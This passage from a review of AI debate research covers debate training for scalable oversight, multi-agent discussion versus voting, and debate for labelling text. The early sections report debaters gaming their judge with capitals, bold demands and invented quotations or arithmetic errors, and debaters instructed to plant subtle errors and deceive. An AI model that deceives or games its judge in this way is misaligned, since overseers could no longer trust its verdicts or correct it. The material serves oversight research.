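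With a critic present, the impersonations did not take hold, although the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty. The critic often did what the theory hopes for. In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression and answered about 15.86. Its method required a cubic equation to have three real solutions, and the critic pointed out in a few sentences that at the proposer's chosen value the equation has only one. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed, and rejected the answer. (The true minimum is about 15.97.)

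At other times the critic quibbled, for instance about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. This sometimes won it a vote or two but rarely a majority. It conceded often at the start of training and hardly ever at the end. In most runs, the critic was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, and in another version to present the strongest evidence against the solution. It ended up behaving the same way under both instructions because the reward was the same.

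Kenton and colleagues also describe attempts by the critic to hack the judge, using bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge recognise a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In preliminary runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge was rejecting nearly every answer, so the reward no longer depended on being right.

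A word limit prevented the collapse. The team tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess, but did not limit its private reasoning. All three limits gave similar results, though the critic became more aggressive at 150 words. The limit works because length sways this judge, but it also keeps the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues expect that debate training will normally lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

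### A weaker judge and one more turn

In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its assessments to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve a problem by itself, so it had to rely on what the debaters wrote. Under RLAIF, reward hacking developed faster with this judge than with the original one. A critique slowed the decline in the MCC, and a rebuttal by the proposer slowed it further. With both, the proposer was nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate with the stronger judge.

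The transcripts are less encouraging than the figures. With only a critique, the critic mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Adding a rebuttal gave the proposer a chance to expose these inventions, and the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and reached better verdicts. But neither side argued well even then, and the proposer's rebuttals included capital letters and accusations against the critic.

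In preliminary tests with the original judge, adding a rebuttal did not help. Elasky and colleagues had also found that speeches after the critic's opening statement rarely changed a verdict. The value of a further turn therefore seems to depend on how much the judge can check alone. It also seems to depend on the task, since rebuttals worsened results on the Lean proofs.

### Debaters told to mislead

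Kenton and colleagues also started some runs with instructions to deceive, which told the proposer to solve the problem privately, plant one subtle error, and present a wrong final answer convincingly. At first it followed them, with mixed success. In some solutions it mentioned that it was supposed to be wrong, and in others it gave an answer that its working did not support.

Training overrode these instructions. Late in training, the solutions looked like those of a model that had never received them. Accuracy started much lower than with normal instructions, but each method reached about the same peak. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win votes than hiding an error. With the original judge, debate again kept accuracy and the MCC more stable than RLAIF did.

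In another condition, with the weakened judge, the critic also had instructions to bring about the wrong verdict. It kept inventing arithmetic errors until the end of training. This made the judge's verdicts worse, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates without deceptive instructions.

The result shows that the reward can outweigh an instruction. It is much weaker evidence about a model that has acquired a deceptive aim through training, a case Kenton and colleagues leave to future work. RLAIF overcame the instructions too, so the recovery is not specific to debate, but debate also protected against the judge hacking that came afterwards. Two deceptive players could still cooperate to fool the judge, and Kenton and colleagues note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win.

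### Why the two training experiments differ

Wells and colleagues emphasise that judge hacking became worse under debate, while Kenton and colleagues emphasise that debate reduced it. Both found that debate produced more accurate proposers than the same judge without a critic. The experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
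| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | MATH, harder levels; the debaters could already solve most of them | Competition mathematics with room for improvement |
| Debaters' reasoning | Limited to 768 tokens (word pieces) | No such limit |
| Critiques | No special word limit | At most 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Runs | One per method | Three of RLAIF, four of debate, one of RLVR |
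| Judge under debate | Rejected more and more correct solutions | MCC stable for much longer than under RLAIF |

Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most MATH problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues had to weaken it by cutting its reasoning short. When most solutions are correct and the judge recognises them as correct, a critic has few real errors to find, so it can raise its reward mainly by getting the judge to reject correct solutions. On harder problems, looking for real errors also raises its reward.

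The word limit is probably at least as important. In preliminary runs without one, Kenton and colleagues saw critics dominate the debate on the harder problems and with the more capable models, much as Wells and colleagues did. Both experiments suggest that an unrestricted critic learns to hack the judge, but only Kenton and colleagues went on to report results with a restriction that works. Nobody has yet varied the word limit, the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the judge separately, so we can only guess how much each contributes.

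The teams also considered different kinds of reward hacking. RLAIF has only a proposer, so its errors are mostly wrong solutions that the judge accepts. Adding a critic prevents many of these errors but leads the judge to reject some correct solutions. These rejections do less harm as long as correct answers still receive more reward than wrong ones.

### The cost of a critic, and whether it has to learn

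Debate training needs more steps than RLAIF to reach its peak. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, to a quarter of its usual value to keep two-player training stable. Only half of each batch of examples trains the proposer, since the other half trains the critic. The same weights serve both roles, so learning one may interfere with learning the other, but separate models would take twice the memory. Using very small models to save money may not work at all, since Guan and Hou failed to train a prover and an estimator with one billion parameters.

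Two simpler remedies that used no critic failed. Kenton and colleagues tried showing the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarding the one it preferred, on the theory that a correct solution would make the errors in an incorrect one easier to see. The model hacked this judge even faster. They also had the proposer write short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than under ordinary RLAIF and fell more quickly, perhaps because training mostly taught the model the format.

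The best-of-N results suggest that the largest saving would come from a frozen critic, one that does not learn. But when Kenton and colleagues tested debates with a frozen critic, they did no better than RLAIF, and sometimes worse. Debates that allowed a draw did no better either. The team concludes that the critic has to learn together with the proposer. Because these tests were preliminary and the paper describes them only briefly, the disagreement with Arcadia Alignment is unresolved. The results may differ because a proposer in training has thousands of steps in which to discover what a fixed critic overlooks, whereas best-of-N selection only chooses among 50 solutions.

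*RLAC* (2025) uses a different game and finds that critics that learn during training work better than fixed ones. One model writes a text or a program, and the critic names a single thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false date in a biography or an input on which the program fails. An external check then tests whether the error is real. If it is, the critic receives 1 and the writer 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. With an eight-billion-parameter model writing eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65% to 89%. A method that checked every fact reached 87% and needed more than five times as many checks.

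In that game, a critic cannot win just by sounding confident. Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests how much this matters. They kept the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, basing its reward on the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It had trouble convincing this judge, whose votes may be too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. An external check like the one in *RLAC* would avoid this difficulty, but fuzzy tasks have no such check, so the judge has to decide whether an objection is valid.

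## Discussion among models to improve reasoning

In multi-agent discussion, often called "multi-agent debate", several models answer a question, revise their answers after reading one another's, and then vote. The models are often copies of the same one, and the number of rounds is usually fixed in advance. The table compares this format with debate:

| | Debate | Multi-agent discussion |
|---|---|---|
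| Goal | Supervise models whose work the judge cannot reliably check alone | Get more accurate answers from existing models |
| Incentives | One side's gain is the other's loss | All models try to find the right answer, and none gains by defeating another |
| Weaker judge | Essential | Usually absent, since a vote decides |
| Measure of success | Accuracy of the judge's verdicts, or of the proposer after training | Accuracy of the group's final answer |

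A discussion is only worth holding if it beats other ways of spending the same computing power on the same models.

### Two early formats

Du, Li and colleagues introduced this procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). They reported that several copies of ChatGPT did better than one on arithmetic, factual questions and biographies.

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) gave the models opposed roles. They had noticed that a model reviewing its own work rarely changes a wrong answer. One model answers, a second is told to disagree, and a third acts as judge. The judge can end the debate after any round by accepting an answer as correct, and otherwise picks an answer after three rounds.

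One of the 200 trick questions asks how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius. The answer is four, because the trip around the large circle adds one turn to the obvious three. The second model pointed this out, and the judge accepted it. GPT-3.5 answered 26% of the questions correctly alone, 29.5% with a majority vote over several attempts, and 37% when two models debated before a judge.

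Discussion among models resembles debate, but the judge is usually a copy of the debaters, and its role is to find an answer, not to supervise them. Some conflict helped, but in translation tests, models told to disagree on every point did worse than models given milder instructions. Liang and colleagues also warn that judges favour output from their own model, because a GPT-4 judge preferred GPT-4's translations to GPT-3.5's. However, GPT-4 was also the better translator, so the preference may have been justified.

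### Voting over the same number of answers

A model often gives different answers to the same question on different attempts. Taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency, is usually more reliable than relying on a single attempt. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared self-consistency with Du and colleagues' procedure, using three copies of GPT-3.5 and all 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

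| Answers generated per problem | Majority vote | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one exchange) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two exchanges) |

Discussion did slightly better than a vote over three answers, the comparison Du and colleagues had made, but discussion used six answers. When both methods used the same number of answers, voting did better.

Discussion can turn a correct majority into an incorrect one. In an invented example, five models add 5, 8 and 28, and the correct total is 41.

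| Model | First answer | After reading the others |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 41 |
| B | 41 | 31 |
| C | 41 | 31 |
| D | 31 | 31 |
| E | 31 | 41 |

At first, three models give the correct answer, 41, and two answer 31. During the discussion, one model switches from 31 to 41 and two switch from 41 to 31, so 31 wins the vote by three to two.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) explains why discussion may bring no gain on average. In its theory, a model holds a weight for each possible answer and increases that weight whenever it reads the answer from another model. Suppose a model's weights are 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from models like itself, and on average three of them are right. The weights become 9 and 6, so the model is still right 60% of the time. Any improvement over a single model must then come from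 the vote. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) averages the results of Choi, Zhu and Li over 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. Accuracy was 67.0% for a single answer, 74.7% for a vote over five answers, and 71.5% after the five models had discussed their answers.

The theory assumes that models count answers without assessing the reasons for them. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Hu and colleagues (2025) start from other assumptions and prove that discussion can beat voting.

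If models do assess reasons, the result depends on how accurate they are at the start. Let *a* be the share of wrong answers that a round corrects and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that a round lowers the average model's accuracy whenever that accuracy is already above

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 30% and *b* = 10%, the threshold is 75%. Models that start at 60% rise to 66%, while models that start at 90% fall to 84%.

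Even the first group may become less accurate through discussion. Suppose five models answer a question with two possible answers, and each is independently right 60% of the time. Their majority vote is then right 68% of the time. If discussion raises each model's accuracy to 66% but makes them all agree, the vote is right only 66% of the time.

### Tests at equal cost

Comparing equal numbers of answers still favours discussion, because each model must also read what the others wrote. For *K* models and *T* rounds, including the first, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the same number of tokens would pay for

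*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

independent answers, where *r* is the share of an ordinary attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With three models, three rounds and *r* = 0.8, that is about 19 answers instead of nine.

The broadest recent test is by Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, who used 23 models with downloadable weights, most of them small. Three copies of a model discussed each question for three rounds, and the comparison was a vote over nine answers. The table shows average accuracy:

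| Task | One answer | Discussion | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Only the difference on common-sense questions is statistically significant, and it favours voting. Discussion used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting. The models corrected one another, making about two helpful changes of answer for every harmful one. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange, but voting with the same number of answers worked at least as well.

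Mixing different models did not change this. Across 80 teams of three different models, discussion was one point less accurate than a vote over nine answers from the same team. Giving the models different personalities reduced accuracy further.

A technical fault at first made discussion look worse than it was. Some transcripts were so long that they left no room for a final answer, and the missing answers were scored as wrong. When Ferreira and colleagues repeated the affected runs with more room, a deficit of 1.8 points almost disappeared. Other studies may contain the same error.

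Most other comparisons had similar results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined nine studies of multi-agent systems, most of which used some form of discussion. Of 123 results in which such a system beat a single answer, 53 showed no advantage over repeated sampling. In a new test with equal numbers of tokens, discussion scored 1.5 points lower than voting on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that identical models with seven to eight billion parameters did no better in discussion than when each revised its answer alone, although discussion used two to three times as many tokens.

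In some studies, however, discussion did slightly better. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage, with many gains and losses cancelling out. In *MADIAVE* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o inferred product attributes that a listing did not state explicitly. After five rounds of discussion, they were right 87.9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a vote over ten answers. Both methods made ten calls to the model, but the model had to process more text in the discussion.

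### Knights, knaves and spies

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) studied what happens inside a discussion, using logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. The models have to work out each player's role from the players' statements. Each model first proposes a full solution. The group then discusses one player at a time, and the models can revise their answer for that player before moving on to the next. A vote on each role decides the final solution, and a stronger model breaks ties.

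| Players in the puzzle | Group correct, before → after | Average model correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% → 69% | 35% → 77% |
| 6 | 6% → 47% | 27% → 56% |
| 8 | 3% → 36% | 23% → 45% |

These gains are far larger than in the other studies, but they do not show that discussion works better than voting over the same number of answers. In a four-player puzzle, each model responds about ten times, while the pre-discussion figures use only one response per model. The first vote was also less accurate than the average model, probably because weaker models outvoted the strongest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from weaker models adopting the strongest model's solution.

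Wu and colleagues varied six factors: the number of models, the mix of models, whether the models saw each other's confidence, the order of discussion, the number of passes and the size of the puzzle. The ability of the models mattered most, and smaller puzzles were easier. A diverse team helped modestly if it contained strong models. Showing confidence, changing the order and adding a second pass made no significant difference. Larger teams did better, but the researchers enlarged a team by adding the strongest model, so the improvement may not be due to the number of models.

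The transcripts show that the pressure to conform can be strong. Models that began in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the stronger models, corrected itself in 34% of cases, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one team did so in less than 4%. Models rarely overturned a wrong majority, but of all the changes, this one was most strongly linked to a correct final solution. Discussions also went better when they began without a clear majority.

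### Training a model to discuss

Models usually learn to solve problems alone, so they may be poor at using other solutions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, propose Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, which trains one model for both tasks:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem.
2. The program picks two of them. In the more successful version, one has the most common answer and the other the second most common.
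3. The model reads both, in random order, and writes up to eight new solutions.
4. A correct final answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, in step 1 as well as in step 3.

This is a form of RLVR because the reward comes from known answers. There is no judge to persuade, and the model is not rewarded for defending a particular solution.

The method targets the gap in Choi and colleagues' theory. In the earlier example, the model started with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one, and reading five answers added 3 and 2. Suppose the model also assesses the arguments, and this adds 4 to the right answer's weight and 1 to the wrong answer's. The totals become 13 and 7, and its accuracy rises from 60% to 65%. Training should make that assessment more accurate.

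Liu and colleagues tested groups of five copies on four sets of mathematics problems. The average results for the largest model, Qwen3-8B, were:

| | Ordinary RLVR | Self-debate training |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 52.7% | 56.3% |
| Vote over five answers | 54.2% | 56.7% |
| The five models after one exchange | 53.6% | 61.6% |
| Vote over 32 answers (four on the easiest set) | 58.0% | 65.0% |

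Discussion slightly lowered the group's accuracy after ordinary training but raised it by 4.9 points after self-debate training. The model also improved when working alone. The extra solutions it wrote during training may account for some of these gains. Two smaller models gained less.

The vote over five answers is an easy baseline to beat, because the discussion used ten answers. One exchange among five models can take as many tokens as nearly 30 independent answers, according to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula. The last row of the table is therefore closer to a fair comparison, and voting still does better there, as it does for both smaller models. The training clearly makes discussion more useful, but these results do not show that discussion is the best use of the trained model.

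More rounds usually helped at first and then reduced accuracy. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the models becoming more alike. If the correlation between their answers is *ρ*, then *N* models count in a vote as only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two.

Training for discussion can also make a model dependent on it. Models trained with another method, *MADA-RL* (2026), lost 5.2 points of accuracy when they worked alone, more than the comparison models did.

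### Resolving a disagreement before judgment

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* combines discussion with a weaker judge. Two models that have given different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Each then states its confidence, keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and the judge reads the exchange.

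The experiment used expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models was right. The table shows the average accuracy of two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B:

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Stronger model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% |

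Disagreement resolution averaged 62.1% over both pairs. Debate averaged 49.2%, about what the judge would get by picking one of the two models' answers at random. But the advantage of disagreement resolution depends heavily on the pair. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judge did better by reading two independent cases, and better still by accepting Claude's answer. Only GLM and Kimi reached more accurate conclusions together than the stronger of the two had reached alone.

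The judge had little influence on these results. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. When both models settled on the wrong answer (an "agreement trap" in the paper's terms), the judge almost never rejected it. The protocol also assumes that the models reason honestly. The results are therefore better evidence about how two cooperative models can settle a disagreement than about how a weak judge can supervise them.

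### When discussion can beat voting

Discussion has the clearest theoretical advantage when the models have different evidence. If they have all read the same question, their messages can prompt further thought but cannot add information. Separate pieces of evidence may be useless on their own. For example, if three people each see one coin, nobody can tell whether the number of heads is odd until all three report what they saw.

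Current models may still fail to use this advantage. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test with divided evidence, discussion was more accurate than a vote that used less compute, but it still scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models did better when the messages they received were irrelevant.

When models share the same evidence, discussion is most promising if a wrong answer is easy to recognize once someone points out the error. *When Debate Helps* (2026) argues that discussion helps only if at least one model proposes the right answer and the final choice depends on checking the answers rather than counting them. A correct minority can then win, which is impossible under a simple vote.

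Essays and other open-ended work may not produce identical answers to count. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing discussion with a single model that reads several independent drafts and writes the final version, with both methods using the same number of tokens.

Sampling and voting is a better default than discussion for questions with short answers and shared evidence. A developer who has several different models can also pool their votes. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, pooling often beat the best member of a weak or middling team by more than ten points on knowledge questions, and adding a discussion usually made the result slightly worse.

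## Debate for classifying and grading text

Labels are short answers that a program can count, so voting is a strong alternative to debate for classification too. But many labelling tasks have no solution to check against. For example, whether a post reports a life event depends on written guidelines and how people read them. In such tasks, an argument might help a judge notice a phrase or rule it would otherwise miss.

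### From a post to a label

A classifier takes a text and a fixed set of labels, and returns one or more of the labels. Take an invented post: "Six weeks since the divorce came through. New flat, same job, and I still set the table for two." If the only question is whether the post reports a life event, a debate can settle it as follows:

1. A program sends the post to two copies of a model. It tells one to argue that the post reports a life event and the other to argue that it does not.
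2. One debater points to the divorce and the move. The other replies that both are in the past and that the post is really about loneliness.
3. The judge reads the post, the arguments and the guidelines. If the guidelines count any recent upheaval that the author mentions, it answers yes.

With more than two labels, a developer can add a debater for each one, or let every model defend the labels it chose itself. The second arrangement is closer to multi-agent discussion: the models usually read one another's reasons and answer again, and a judge steps in only if they still disagree. Here is how it might go for the same post, when a post can have several labels:

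| Label | Model A, before → after | Model B, before → after | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship and loss | yes → yes | yes → yes | yes |
| Lifestyle and environment | yes → yes | no → yes | yes |
| Mental health | no → no | yes → yes | no (judge) |
| Career and education | no → no | no → no | no |

Model B had overlooked the new flat and accepts the correction. The models still disagree about whether setting the table for two is a sign of a mental-health problem, so the judge decides.

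### Life events, symptoms and posts about children

*Automated Data Enrichment using Confidence-Aware Fine-Grained Debate among Open-Source LLMs* (Mao, Hills and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of discussion on three labelling tasks. Two used 350 Reddit posts, one labelling life events and the other symptoms of mental illness. The third used 381 Facebook posts, labelled for the kinds of information that parents disclose about their children. Experts had labelled all the posts. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B discussed the labels, and the larger Llama 3.3 70B settled remaining disagreements. Each model also saw a confidence score from 1 to 10 for every label, which showed where the other was unsure.

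The table shows macro-F1, averaged here over all the labels:

| Method | Life events | Symptoms | Disclosures about children |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, best model | 0.737 | 0.683 | 0.808 |
| Vote over five answers, best model | 0.735 | 0.687 | 0.814 |
| Two models, judge settles disagreements | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.811 |
| Discussion without confidence scores | 0.730 | 0.661 | 0.812 |
| Discussion with a score for each label | 0.748 | 0.662 | 0.807 |

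The last row uses confidence scores calculated from how uncertain the model was about each word of its reasoning. This version did best on life events but worse than a simple vote on the other two tasks. Another version, which estimated confidence by sampling more answers, did best on symptoms. Even on life events, the last row's lead over a single answer is about one point, which is smaller than the variation of about two points between runs. Better instructions made a larger difference. When Mao and colleagues asked Qwen to consider each label separately and gave it four worked examples, its score on life events rose from 0.669 to 0.727.

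The confidence scores were informative when each applied to a single label. On contested life-event posts, one score for Mistral's whole answer separated its right decisions from its wrong ones only slightly better than chance (0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Separate scores for each label reached 0.81.

The method's main advantage may be that it needs less computation. The two models initially disagreed on only about 26% of posts, and they discussed only those. They averaged about 2.5 answers per post, compared with five for the vote, though the discussion also requires longer prompts and sometimes a judge. Sampling ten extra answers to estimate confidence on each contested post raises the average to about five. On this evidence, discussing only the contested posts works roughly as well as voting and takes a similar amount of computation or less.

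### Social norms in 75 countries

In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) asked models whether the characters in a short story follow the etiquette of their country. The roughly 2,600 stories cover 75 countries, and each is labeled yes, no or neither. In the main experiments, the prompt stated the relevant norm, so the models had to apply a rule more than remember one. Stating the norm raised Llama 3's accuracy from 49.5% to 63.7%.

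Ki and colleagues paired seven models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, in all 21 possible combinations. The two models in each pair answered, commented on each other's answers and then answered again. If they still disagreed, Gemma 2 27B chose the label. In 20 of the 21 pairs, the final labels were more accurate than those the models chose alone.

Some pairs benefited from the exchange. Aya 23 was right 65.8% of the time alone and 77.5% after exchanging comments with Llama 3, a weaker model. Choosing the right answer whenever either model had initially given it would have yielded only 72.9%, so the pair must have found some correct answers that neither had given at first. Part of the gain may come from having a second attempt. Both models did better after the exchange than after reflecting on their own answers in only 9 of the 21 pairings.

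The larger problem for a developer is that the judge, Gemma 2 27B, reached 79.2% when it answered the questions alone, and only two of the pairings matched that. A developer who can run this judge would usually get better results by asking it directly, without the other two models.

### Software requirements and company reports

Software engineers distinguish functional requirements, which state what a program must do, from non-functional ones, which state how well it must do it. A sentence such as "The system shall show search results within two seconds" contains some of each. Oriol, Motger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies to Enhance Requirements Engineering with Large Language Models*, assigned one debater to each label, with GPT-4o in every role, and tested the method on 621 requirements:

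| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.6% | €0.43 |
| One argument for each label, then a judge | 81.6% | €6.98 |
| The same with a rebuttal from each side | 82.5% | €14.41 |

The nine-point gain is large, and nearly all of it came before either debater had replied to the other. But the single model wrote an average of only 14 tokens per requirement, little more than the label, while the cheaper debate produced about 730. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gain came from opposed arguments and how much from reasoning about the requirement at all. For the price of the cheaper debate, the single model could also have labelled every requirement 16 times. Oriol and colleagues did not test this, or a single model that reasoned before labelling.

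Lee and Kim (2026), in *TRAE*, did include self-consistency. Their system sorts sentences from company documents into environmental, social, governance and irrelevant. Three inexpensive models label each sentence, and the label stands if they agree with enough confidence. Otherwise each model argues for its own label and a stronger model decides. On 6,000 Korean sentences, the labels matched those of experts as follows:

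| Method | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| One model | 79.2% |
| Self-consistency | 79.9% |
| Three models combined | 80.2% |
| Full system | 82.7% |

Debate accounts for about 1.5 points of the improvement, and a preliminary filter for irrelevant sentences accounts for about one point. The single-model figure matches that of the weakest of the three models, and the best scored 80.3% in another of the paper's analyses. Lee and Kim also never had the stronger judge label the uncertain sentences without the debate arguments, so the gain from debate may come from the judge's own ability.

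Their most useful result is that agreement between the models before any debate was a good sign that a label was right. At the strictest setting, the three models agreed with high confidence on 42% of the sentences, and 94.6% of those labels matched the experts'. The other sentences went to debate, and the published totals imply that about 74% of the resulting labels matched. A developer can therefore use agreement among cheap models to decide which labels to accept and which to send to an expert.

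### True and false news

In the misinformation system of Han, Zheng and Tang (2025), in *Debate-to-Detect*, four debaters argue that a claim is real and four that it is fake. They give opening statements, rebuttals, free debate and closing statements. Five judges then each divide seven points between the sides, one judge for each of five criteria: factuality, reliability of sources, reasoning, clarity and ethics. The total of 35 is odd, so there can be no tie. In one debate, the side defending the claim that strong liquor prevents COVID-19 lost by 10 points to 25. (A system for health claims in *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) instead has a single judge, who can call for another round if neither side is convincing.)

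Han, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Detection*, added a search for evidence on Wikipedia. They also compared debate with RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that they fine-tuned on labelled examples. All the other methods in the table use GPT-4o:

| Method | Weibo posts | English-language news | Snopes fact-checks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.1% | 66.3% | 60.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.0% | 72.3% | 66.7% |
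| Two debaters and one judge | 77.0% | 74.8% | 68.5% |
| Debate-to-Detect | 82.2% | 81.7% | 74.1% |
| The same with evidence | 83.6% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 79.8% | 81.2% | 75.3% |

Simple debate was less accurate than RoBERTa on all three sets, and the elaborate version beat RoBERTa on all three only when given evidence. Evidence also helped without debate. On the Snopes claims, a single direct answer with evidence was 69.4% accurate, slightly better than simple debate without evidence. None of the baselines was a vote that used as many model calls as the elaborate debate. Fine-tuning remains a good choice for anyone who has enough labelled examples.

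### Marking answers

Grading is also classification, where the text is someone's answer and the label is right or wrong, a score, or the better of two answers. In ChatEval (2023), models playing the general public gave a first verdict, discussed it and decided, while others played critics or expert referees. In DEBATE (2024), a devil's advocate challenged the model that scored a text.

Discussion between judges has done badly at grading answers as right or wrong. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 judges with up to 14 billion parameters on answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The judge received the question, the reference answer and a student model's solution. In the discussions, three judges gave verdicts, criticised one another and revised for up to five rounds. If they could not agree, the majority verdict was used.

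No debating group did as well as its best member working alone. The best group, three copies of Qwen3-4B, scored 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for a single copy. The best group of different models was 3.3 points less accurate than its strongest member. Voting without discussion didn't reduce accuracy, but it barely improved it. The best panel of three reached 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

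Laddha and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives judges little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread to a judge who had been correct. The reference answer is probably another reason, because a judge who can compare the solution with it needs a critic less than the judges of Elasky and colleagues, who had no reference answer. The finding therefore applies to marking with an answer key and provides little evidence about answers that nobody can check.

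### Discussion can make judges less consistent

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, studied how discussion affects judges who choose the better of two answers. They changed something that should not affect the verdict and measured how often it stayed the same. After its initial verdict, the judge exchanged views with a critic, whom the instructions encouraged to disagree. The table gives the share of unchanged verdicts when GPT-4o-mini played both roles on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions:

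| Change | Judge alone | After one exchange | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Making one answer longer | 71.6% | 63.7% | 59.8% |
| Adding that most people prefer one answer | 74.6% | 66.7% | 70.4% |
| Telling the judge to reason first | 83.5% | 73.1% | 71.9% |

Every pairing of judge and critic became less consistent after the first exchange, and later exchanges did not reverse the drop. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. But some of the drop could be noise, because a discussion adds generated text that can vary between runs, so some verdicts might change even if the prompt stayed the same. The study also measures whether verdicts are stable, not whether they are correct.

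Pooling independent verdicts worked better. When GPT-4o-mini read three other models' verdicts before giving its own, 84.6% of its verdicts stayed the same when the order of the answers changed. A critic that the researchers had modified to ignore the order of the answers also helped, and the figure after three exchanges was 83.1%. This suggests that the harm comes from what the critic contributes, and that discussion itself need not make a judge less consistent.

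### Questions on which people disagree

All these scores assume that each text has one correct label. Suppose 60 out of 100 annotators (the people who assign the reference labels) think the post about the divorce shows a mental-health problem, and 40 do not. A dataset that records only the majority's label counts "no" as an error, even though 40 annotators chose it.

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected about 900 questions of this kind, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and unsolved problems such as whether there are parallel universes. For the four of their ten sources with suitable records of human answers, they chose questions on which opinion was divided, in most cases with no more than 70% of people giving the same answer. They then tested five models in three roles:

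- As an answerer, the model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable.
- As a judge, it compared or scored a short argument for each side, and could give them equal marks.
- In a debate, two copies argued over three rounds and a third named a winner or declared a tie.

Models were generally most neutral when they answered directly. In debates, nearly all of them became less neutral on moral dilemmas, controversial questions, matters of taste and unsolved problems. Exceptions included Llama 3.1 8B, which declared more ties on cultural norms. The share of ties depended mainly on the judge model and hardly at all on the debaters. Radharapu and colleagues take this as a sign that judges keep their own stance whatever the debaters argue.

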